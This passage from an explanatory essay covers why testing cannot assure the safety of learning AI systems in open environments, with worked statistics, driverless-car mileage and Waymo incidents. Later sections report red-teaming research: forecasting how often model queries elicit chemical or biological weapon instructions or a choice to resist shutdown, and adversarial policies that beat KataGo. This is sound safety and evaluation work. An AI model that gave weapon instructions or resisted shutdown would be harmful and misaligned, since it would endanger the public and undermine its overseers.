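# Open and closed environments as a source of risk for learning AI systems

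## What makes an environment closed or open

A machine learning system's behaviour comes from training on data, not from written instructions for each case. Its designers therefore learn how it behaves mostly by testing it, and they can test only cases they thought of or collected. How much they learn from these tests depends on where the system is used. In a closed environment, the possible inputs, participants, actions and rules are fixed and known to the designers. In an open environment, inputs, participants or consequences can appear that the designers could not have listed. A board game is close to closed, while a city street or the public internet is open. Most real settings are open in some respects and closed in others.

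In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Deployment is release into actual use. If the parameters stay the same during use, the model is frozen. Engineers may later train a new version and swap it in, but use itself does not change the model. In online learning, the system changes during use, learning from the data that its use produces. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. When its camera picks up a guest it cannot match, the robot asks for a name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise the guest, with no engineer involved. It must first be able to tell that the newcomer is a guest, since it might be a dog or a police officer. An agent is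 an AI system that works towards a goal by taking actions with tools, observing the results and continuing. It can run on a frozen model or learn during use.

### Five dimensions of openness

In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) list the openness of the deployment environment as one factor that makes a system risky. They expect a cleaning robot to fail more often in a park, where it has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground, than in an apartment, where it mostly does not. They call the apartment closed, but it is closed only compared with the park, since something unplanned, such as a visiting toddler, can still turn up. They treat openness as separate from two other factors, how much the system's actions matter and how many people it affects. They use the standards body ISO's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with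 its likelihood. Their argument about openness concerns the likelihood, so accidents in a closed environment can still be severe, as when a strong industrial robot kills someone in a closed cell.

An environment can be open in several respects: which inputs arrive, who can send them, what the system can do, whether the rules and surroundings change, and whether use changes the system itself. A single scale from closed to open hides these differences.

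Researchers have formalised the input dimension most fully. Write x for an input and y for its correct label. Liu and colleagues set out three standard kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A camera system trained on summer roads meets snow, and a stop sign is still a stop sign.
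- Prior probability shift: P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan.
- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. An identical input now deserves a different answer.

All three shifts can occur in a closed environment, because Liu and colleagues take the closed-world assumption in machine learning to rule out only new classes. They consider the world open when an input arrives that belongs to no class in the training data.

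Who supplies the inputs is a separate factor, because people have aims, unlike natural sources of input such as weather. A robot on a production line receives whatever the previous station delivers. A public chatbot receives text from anyone who chooses to use it, including people who want it to misbehave. An agent that browses the web receives input from its users and also from whoever wrote the pages it reads.

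A Go program acts by placing a stone or passing, and the effects stay on the board. Few real actions are so contained. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017) notes that nobody can enumerate all the consequences of an action, long known as the ramification problem, or all its preconditions, known as the qualification problem. For example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in its tail pipe. So the actions of a system that controls only a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake still have open-ended consequences on a public road.

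Environments also change, and sometimes the change is inside the machine. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) lists a flat tyre and a loss of power steering among the novelties of open worlds, after which the same steering command has a different effect. He also lists the Onewheel, a new one-wheeled electric board that automated cars have to recognise.

The last factor is whether the system changes with use. A frozen Go program plays its thousandth match with the same parameters as its first, so its designers' measurements from before release still describe it. A system that learns online keeps changing after release, so those measurements describe an earlier version of it. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives an intermediate case, autonomous driving, in which many initially identical cars collect data and developers then retrain the software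 and issue an update. Another is an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next, which alter what it does later even though its parameters stay fixed.

Here is how five familiar systems come out.

| System | Inputs | Senders | Actions | Rules and surroundings | Change through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Legal positions only | One opponent, limited to legal moves | Place a stone or pass | Fixed | None, if frozen |
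| Factory robot in a fenced cell | Known parts in known places | The production line and trained staff | A fixed set of motions inside the fence | Stable, apart from wear and faults | None, if frozen |
| Driverless taxi in a mapped district | Anything that can turn up on a street | Passengers, other road users, passers-by | Few controls, with physical consequences | Roadworks, weather, new kinds of vehicle | Usually through updates by developers |
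| Public chatbot | Any text, often images as well | Anyone with access | Text, on which people may act | Language, events and users' habits all move | None between versions, unless it keeps memories |
| Agent with web access | Any page, file or message | Its user and every author it reads | Forms, messages, code, purchases | Sites change without notice, partly through the agent's own actions | Notes and memories may accumulate |

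The rows are not ranked from safest to most dangerous. The chatbot's inputs are about as open as inputs can be, but it only answers. The taxi has few controls and stays within a set district, but almost anything can still enter the road there. Engineers call the stated conditions under which an automated system should work its operational design domain. Only the web agent is, or can be, open in every column.

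### Large is not the same as open

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes 3^361 arrangements, or roughly 10^172. The rules forbid some of them, and no computer could list the rest. But the rules generate every legal arrangement, and a short program can check whether a move is legal. Nothing outside the rules, such as a third colour of stone, ever appears. The player lacks only computing time. Dietterich makes this point about the fully known worlds of early AI research, where uncertainty comes from incomplete computation and deeper search can resolve it.

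Hidden information does little to make a game open. Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, but they know which 52 cards are in the deck. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has 10^161 information sets, which are groups of situations that one player cannot tell apart. In 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus beat four of the world's top ten players at this game without a guaranteed solution to the whole game.

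Dietterich describes a problem from his own field that is tiny compared with Go, but open. Ecologists judge the health of a stream by counting the insects in it, and a vision system was meant to automate the count. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 kinds of insect, and the trained classifier reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net in a real stream also brings up leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for separating novel kinds from the 54 known ones at 20%, meaning that with the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally frequent, each happened about one time in five. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first dealing with novel classes.

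He pictures the difference as four regions. The task is the space of problems the system has to solve. The modelled universe is whatever its features can represent, the known universe is what its designer knows about, and the possible universe is everything else that could happen, presumably without limit. For the rules and positions of Go, the known and the possible coincide. The insect classifier had learned only the features that separate its 54 classes, so its modelled universe went no further than the task and left out species that any specialist could name. Much of what surprises a learning system is, like those species, already known to people but missing from its model. Someone could have listed the 76,000 species in advance, though not everything that a net might bring up.

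Whether an environment counts as closed depends on who has to know its possibilities. Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023), in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, class Go and the video game StarCraft as closed because their risks are known and the remedies well documented. They class the video game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as open. It has more than 600 kinds of monster across 100 levels, and a newcomer who has played only the tutorial keeps being surprised. They concede that the game's lead developers probably have a complete model of it in their heads. So they judge openness by what the learner knows, as Liu and colleagues do when they call novelty specific to an agent.

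An environment can be judged closed or open from the designers' viewpoint or from the trained system's. Both are legitimate, but confusing them causes trouble. An environment can be closed to the designers even though the system has trained on too little of it. For example, people have beaten strong Go programs with odd but legal play. Because Go is closed, designers can generate more positions, search them for failures and train on what they find. They can't generate the missing cases for a street in the same way. Amos-Binks and colleagues complain that developers test autonomous vehicles in closed simulations and then deploy them in the open, where a car may come up behind a truck carrying traffic lights. A vision system can identify each light correctly and still fail to interpret the scene.

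### Open-ended AI and control loops

Open environments are sometimes confused with open-ended AI, which refers to systems that keep generating novelty themselves, such as new designs or new tasks to train on. Proposed formal definitions of open-endedness depend on whether an observer keeps finding the system's output new, which makes it a property of the output, not the environment. An open-ended system can run inside a sealed simulator whose rules its designers know completely, and a frozen program that reads road signs works in an open environment even though it generates nothing new.

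In control engineering, "open" and "closed" describe whether a controller measures its own results. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes whatever happens to the bread. A thermostat is closed-loop because it reads the temperature and corrects any difference from the target. A driverless taxi is also closed-loop, because it constantly corrects its steering from its sensors, but it operates in an open environment. The feedback helps it stay in its lane without limiting what may appear there.

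### From micro-worlds to open-world AI

Early AI researchers chose closed worlds on purpose. In 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert called them "micro-worlds" in MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, an application to the American defence research agency now called DARPA. A micro-world was a model so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. Their main example was a program that talked about toy blocks and moved them. When told that a "steeple" was a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, it built one. Minsky and Papert warned readers not to be too impressed, since the program could not discuss how the faces and edges of a block relate.

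Minsky and Papert meant micro-worlds as working tools, much as an engineer first analyses a machine without friction and then adds the friction back. They planned to build up a collection of them. They were also convinced that the equivalent of fewer than a million statements could orient a powerful intelligence to the real world. That estimate treats the world as a large closed environment that enough written statements could capture.

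*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) makes the underlying assumption explicit. If an airline's records do not show that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk concludes that it does not. This does not follow logically, because the missing fact might be true but unrecorded. Reiter gives an example with four teachers, a to d, and a table showing that a and b teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the set of teachers who do not teach B is empty, since nothing in the table proves that any of them does not. The closed-world assumption counts as false whatever the database cannot prove, so the answer becomes c and d.

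Reiter states that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can even produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that P is true of a or of b. Neither case can be proved separately, so both are false under the closed-world rule, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which exclude such either-or statements. He thought the assumption was warranted in most applications, and it is hard to disagree in the case of flight schedules.

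For logicians, an open world was one where a statement could be true whether or not any observer knew it. Eric Horvitz gave the term a wider meaning in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, his 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He applied it to systems built on the expectation that their sensing, reasoning and representation are incomplete, as they must be when a fairly simple reasoner acts in a complicated world.

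In his 2016 presidential address to the same association, Dietterich placed this in the history of AI. From 1958 to 1984 the field worked on known knowns, such as chess and theorem proving. Around 1980 it took up known unknowns, such as the disease behind a set of symptoms, where a designer can name the uncertain variable and give it a probability. He said a third period was just beginning, in which the field would have to deal with unknown unknowns, which are missing from the model. Dietterich argued that a complete model was impossible and would be undesirable anyway, because a more complex model needs more training data to keep its error rate down.

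The second half of that argument is weaker now. By 2024 companies had trained very large models on much of what people have written, and Dietterich then described the modelled universe of such systems as nearly identical to the known universe, though he cautioned that the learned knowledge may be unreliable. Such a model may well have the features to represent a Onewheel, or any of the 76,000 insects. The possible universe still includes things that are outside both the model and its designers' knowledge.

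DARPA had meanwhile tried to turn the subject into an experimental science through its programme SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues, one of whom worked at DARPA, define the resulting field by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because its designers did not anticipate the conditions or its training data did not cover them. The agent must then detect the novelty, characterise it and adjust, with little time or experience. Retraining by developers does not count, so the driverless fleet that learns through updates falls outside the definition. "Open-world AI" in this sense refers to an ability that an agent might have, and an environment can be open even if nothing in it has that ability.

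SAIL-ON's organisers thought earlier experiments had made agents look better than they were, because the people who built an agent often also chose the novelties it was tested on. The programme therefore kept the ten teams that designed agents separate from the six that evaluated them. The evaluators built generators of novelty for games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds and for image and activity recognition. They sorted the novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. In their examples, the board gains extra columns, rooks and bishops swap starting squares, every piece moves forward one square every three turns, or captured pieces come back after a delay. In another example, the rules and setup stay the same but the opponent tries a new opening, which is novel only to a player who has not met it.

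In a trial, an agent and an ordinary baseline program both began with familiar instances, and the novelty started at a point unknown to the agent. Two ratios measured the response. Novelty reaction performance is the agent's score after the change divided by the baseline's score before it. Performance task improvement is the agent's score after the change divided by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's scores after it. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 40% after, while the agent wins 60% after. The first ratio is 0.75, so the agent does worse than the baseline did before the change. The second is 0.6, so the agent does better than the baseline after the change, since equal scores would give 0.5.

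Unexpectedly, good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Some agents that never adapted did well because their method did not rely on the details that had changed. Several teams taught their agents to characterise novelties, but this did not significantly improve how well the agents adapted to them. Keeping the changes secret ensured that they were real surprises, but it also made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

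One limit of the design is that the evaluators wrote the generators, so someone had thought of every kind of change in advance. The trials were open to the agents and their designers but closed to the evaluators, which is why the evaluators could repeat and score them. On a public street, no one can anticipate every kind of change. Even with this advantage, Holder and colleagues report, the evaluators had no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand, partly because difficulty depends on the agent attempting the task. Without such a measure, an evaluator cannot pick out the hard surprises to test.

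## Why testing cannot cover an open range of inputs

Engineers can rarely try every input a system might receive, so they test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. This conclusion is statistically justified as long as future inputs come from the same source as the sample, in the same proportions. Even then, a system that passes every test may fail more often than one might expect. In an open environment, the proportions can change and new kinds of input can appear, which makes the test results much weaker evidence of how the system will perform.

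### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers with a clean record can ask how large p would have to be to make such a record surprising. The usual threshold is 5%:

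(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that n independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty sets of n tests would have no failures. The true rate may be far below this limit, or zero.

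After 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so at a million uses a day there could still be as many as 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and after 10,000 clean tests there could still be as many as 460 failures a day.

These figures are optimistic, because real tests are seldom independent. A team might write 100 questions and rephrase each one 100 times. If the system treats all versions of a question alike, the team has effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Teams also commonly run a set of tests, fix every failure and run the same set again. The repaired system may well be better, but the rule of three doesn't apply to the second run, because the team fixed the system to pass those same tests.

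More serious harms require a lower limit. In a 2025 talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich gave the example of a driverless truck on a freeway, with an acceptable risk of one death in 10^8 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 300 million hours without a death, or about 34,000 years of nonstop driving for one truck.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

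The rule of three treats all inputs alike, but designers also want to know how often the system will receive a kind of input that is absent from their data. They can estimate this from the number of kinds that appear only once. If N₁ kinds appear exactly once among n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input is of an unseen kind is N₁/n. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

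Suppose we remove one input at random from a collection of n. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, which has probability N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The removed input came from the same source as the next one to arrive, so N₁/n estimates the chance that the next input will be of a new kind.

Suppose a company has logged 100,000 conversations with its chatbot and sorted them by what the user wanted, and 4,000 kinds appear only once. The estimated share of new conversations that will be of kinds absent from the log is 4,000/100,000, or 4%. At a million conversations a day, that is about 40,000 a day. A longer log lowers the share, but only slowly if there are many kinds and each is very rare.

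The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. It is close to 100% if each distinct wording is its own kind, because nearly every conversation is then unique, and zero if the only kinds are "questions" and "requests". The most useful division would group inputs that the system handles in the same way, but designers don't fully know which those are. The estimate also doesn't give the number of unseen kinds or the share of them on which the system would fail. The missing 4% might consist of a few hundred kinds or several million, and the chatbot might handle most of them well.

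Dietterich's insect collection shows how the Good–Turing method can mislead. The collection had 100 specimens of every kind, so no kind appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next insect will be of a new kind is therefore zero, even though the collection lacked most American species. The method needs specimens in the proportions a net would catch them, but the entomologists had collected a fixed number of each kind. Test sets that engineers assemble category by category have the same defect.

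### Counting miles

The best-known application of this arithmetic to a learning system is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At the time of the report, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

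The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and how many to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers. All the figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
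| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Safer cars are harder to assess by this method because there are fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock contrast a whole vehicle with a curtain airbag. Engineers can define the temperatures and types of impact that an airbag will meet and recreate them in a laboratory, but they can't do so for everything that happens on a road. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that their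 report cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made a similar argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier.

Driverless fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

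*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash during these miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. An oncoming car hit and killed the rider, and its driver fled. The human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also includes deaths that were someone else's fault, so with this death counted, their calculation requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Injuries are far more common, and the fleet has long passed the distances in the table for them. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

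Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic about how far a fleet would eventually drive, but their argument about evidence before release still holds. Waymo collected most of these miles by operating a taxi service, which exposed other road users to the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

It is also unclear how many of the miles still count. In the same mailing-list exchange, the safety specialist Koopman objected that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. At 50 million miles a quarter, one week yields just under 4 million miles. If only those counted, a week without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 78 per 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the human rate. Discarding everything before the last update is surely too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But the formula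 cannot be used to determine how much of the old record still applies, so someone has to argue that from knowledge of what changed.

### Forecasting rare failures in language models

Developers of language models face an even larger gap between testing and use. Their test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request many times before complying, and a single trial would probably record a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, wanted more information from each test query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measured the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

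Most queries in a test set have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from a few with larger ones. The method looks at how fast the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that in many cases

−ln p(n) ≈ C·n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants fitted to the data. They transform each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p). Plotted against the logarithm of n, the highest scores then lie close to a straight line. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to the size of the deployment. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a regular pattern: under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three shapes, whatever distribution they came from. The straight line corresponds to one of these,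 the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of about 6 in a million, so that −ln p is 12, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so that −ln p is 9. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −ln p by 0.75. If the pattern continues, −ln p falls to about 5.1 for the riskiest query in 100,000, a probability of 0.6%, and to about 3.8 for the riskiest in a million, a probability of 2.2%. A user who sent that last query a hundred times would probably get the unwanted answer at least once, although no query in the original test had a probability above about 1 in 8,000.

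The same line gives a forecast of the total risk. If each query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one unwanted output is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which can be high even if every pᵢ is low. For example, if a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting an unwanted output, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making that substance. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer rather than of every possible one. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within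 a factor of ten of the true value, but across all settings the forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average.

Underestimates matter most because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did so 72% of the time.

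In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from one model and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query in the larger set would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested how a model's choices in multiple-choice scenarios, such as whether to resist being shut down, varied across 100,000 sets of instructions from hypothetical developers. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where that probability had stayed below one half throughout the test set, which is where a developer would most need a forecast.

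These forecasts improve on counting passes. By the rule of three, 900 clean queries are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 300 failures in the next 90,000, and counting passes can't narrow that range. The forecasts give an estimate, but only by assuming that the line continues, and ten points are weak evidence that it does. A small group of unusually dangerous queries, too rare to appear in the test set, would not affect the line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

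The method also assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test. Real attackers can read the model's reply and change their approach, which the simulated attackers did not do. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release, but note that this does not deal with changes over time.

### When the mix changes

The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate, the mileage calculation and the forecasts from the riskiest queries all depend on future inputs coming from the tested mix. Suppose a chatbot always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of its traffic. A run of 10,000 random tests will miss that kind about 90% of the time. At a million uses a day, the chatbot fails ten times a day, well below the limit of 300 that the rule of three gives after a run with no failures. Then a news story raises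 the request to 1% of traffic. The chatbot itself has not changed, but it now fails 10,000 times a day, about 33 times the limit, which was correct for the old mix.

If designers know the failure rate for each kind of input, they can calculate the overall rate for any mix. Suppose a camera system makes 1 error in 10,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 by night. With 10% night driving the overall rate is 1.9 in 10,000, and with 50% it is 5.5 in 10,000. Even without a forecast of the mix, designers know that the overall rate cannot exceed the night rate of 1 in 1,000. In a closed environment, the highest rate for any kind of input sets a limit that holds however the mix shifts, provided the designers have measured each kind well enough. In an open environment they have no complete list of kinds, so they cannot establish the highest rate.

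Amos-Binks and colleagues compare today's AI systems to home insurers, who know the hazards, such as fire and flood, and can set premiums from long records of how often each occurs and what it costs. In an open world, new hazards keep appearing that have no such record. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger jet landing on a highway. This is very unlikely, but people would still expect a driverless car to avoid the jet.

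Dietterich points out that learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If a system is used mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

Simulation reduces the amount of testing needed, but it still relies on assumptions about normal operation. Engineers can make dangerous situations much more common in a simulator than they are in reality, count the failures, and weight each one by how likely it is in normal operation. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality, each failure in it counts for a thousandth. Dietterich describes a study of an aircraft system that recognises runways, in which a targeted search of this kind put 57.2% of the simulated cases in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. The study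 estimated the true failure probability at 5.8 in 1,000. That estimate is only as accurate as the engineers' model of normal operation, and it excludes failures in any situation they left out of the simulator.

Waymo's move onto freeways shows that a long record may not show how a system will behave in new conditions. Its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, mostly on city streets, and the company compares its crashes with human benchmarks for surface streets. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles later banned the cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The ban left the service on surface streets in place.

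### Whether safety can be proved

Dietterich argues that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world. A controller can be cautious only if it can detect when its perception is unreliable. Engineers can use data to estimate the uncertainty that comes from chance in familiar situations, such as sensor noise. Other uncertainty comes from ignorance, when the system encounters something it has never learned about. To react, it must detect that the new thing differs from everything in its training. But its features, like the insect classifier's, come mainly from its training task, and a new object may have the same features as a familiar one. Dietterich sees no way to guarantee that the features will distinguish every new thing from familiar ones, and a proof of safety would need that guarantee.

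He applies the argument to prediction as well as perception. A driverless car has to predict how toddlers, deer and kangaroos will move, and how people will move on devices that went on sale after its designers trained it.

The argument is convincing against any proof that depends on the system recognising whatever it meets, but less so against narrower claims. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a car will stop in time for any solid object, even one it cannot identify, if its sensors detect the object at a stated distance and the brakes and road surface perform as specified. Dietterich accepts proofs of this kind if they state their assumptions openly, and he suggests measuring progress by how much engineers reduce those assumptions. Such a proof cannot establish that the assumptions hold on a given street on a given day.

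Most release decisions are made without proof. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, and only while it operates within a defined scope. They accept that no system is free of risk, and they make any declaration of assurance conditional on retesting at intervals or after significant events. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that regulators would revise as pilot studies produced evidence. Jones and colleagues propose updating their forecasts during use, which would make them less vulnerable to a shift in the mix of inputs.

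A rough limit can still guide a decision. After 10,000 clean tests, a company that releases its chatbot at once for a million uses a day has to allow for 300 failures a day, compared with three if it starts with 10,000 uses a day. After 30 days at the lower volume without a failure, it has 310,000 clean trials, and the limit for a million uses a day falls to about ten failures. The company has proved nothing about the open world, but it has learned something relevant at a much lower risk. This reasoning holds only if the company would have noticed a failure and the first users resemble later ones; if later users differ, it has to start counting again.

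This approach suits failures that are visible, frequent enough to count and limited in their damage. It is much weaker where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because the evidence that should have changed the decision appears only when the harm occurs. It also depends on people continuing to do the work. Dietterich, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as something an organisation must maintain against disturbances. He lists budget cuts and staff reductions among these disturbances, along with novelty in the environment, because the people who notice near misses and update the system may be gone by the time something new appears.

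## How people find the inputs that make a system fail

The mix of inputs can shift by accident or because someone wants the system to fail. Such a person tries an input, looks at the response and uses it to choose the next one, rather than drawing inputs at random from normal use.

### From chance to search

If a system fails on a fraction p of ordinary inputs, an ordinary user encounters a failure about once every 1/p tries. If a chatbot fails on one request in a million, for example, a user who sends 20 requests a day would wait about 137 years on average to see a failure.

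Now suppose the chatbot fails only when a request has 20 particular features, each of which appears independently in half of all requests. All 20 appear together in about one in a million requests (1 in 2^20). But someone who can tell from each reply whether a change brought the failure closer can test the features one at a time, in about 20 requests. Even if the replies vary so much that each feature takes ten requests to test, the search takes 200 requests, which is perhaps an afternoon's work.

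The shortcut works only if the searcher can see partial progress. If the replies look the same until all 20 features are in place, the searcher does hardly better than chance. Most real systems probably fall between these cases, and a searcher can also start from inputs that worked on a similar system.

Once someone has found a failing input, others can use it without searching. At a million requests a day, the chatbot in the example fails by accident about once a day. If the finder publishes the request and 5,000 people send it the next day, it fails 5,000 times. The rule of three doesn't apply to that day, because the mix of requests has changed.

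### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go makes a good test case for this kind of search, because an attacker can do only what the rules allow. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network learned by playing against itself. It suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses it to look ahead before choosing a move.

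The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. They gave it no access to KataGo's parameters, but they let it play against a frozen copy as often as it needed and run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Against a strong version, the attacker would at first have lost almost every game and learned little, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. This gave it the partial progress that a search needs.

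The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

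Researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than any human. The attack's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo examined a million positions per move and to 72% at ten million, in samples of 50 games each. But examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

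The attacker was not good at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. Finding that weakness took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, or roughly six years on one graphics processor of the type used. Repeating the attack took much less work. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people used the same attack against four more programs.

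KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analysed games with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Most of these players were presumably trying to play good Go, and good play rarely leads to the positions on which KataGo fails.

Holder and colleagues cite the ring attack as an example of open-world novelty, even though every move in it is legal. Fixed rules limit each move an opponent can make, but still allow many sequences of moves. In Go, the first four stones can be placed in about 17 billion ways. KataGo's designers could have generated the losing positions themselves, but they would have needed a reason to look for them.

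### Whether the defences held

Once the attack was public, defenders knew which weakness to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses that used this knowledge. They trained new attackers against each defended program, as a real opponent would, instead of only replaying the old attack.

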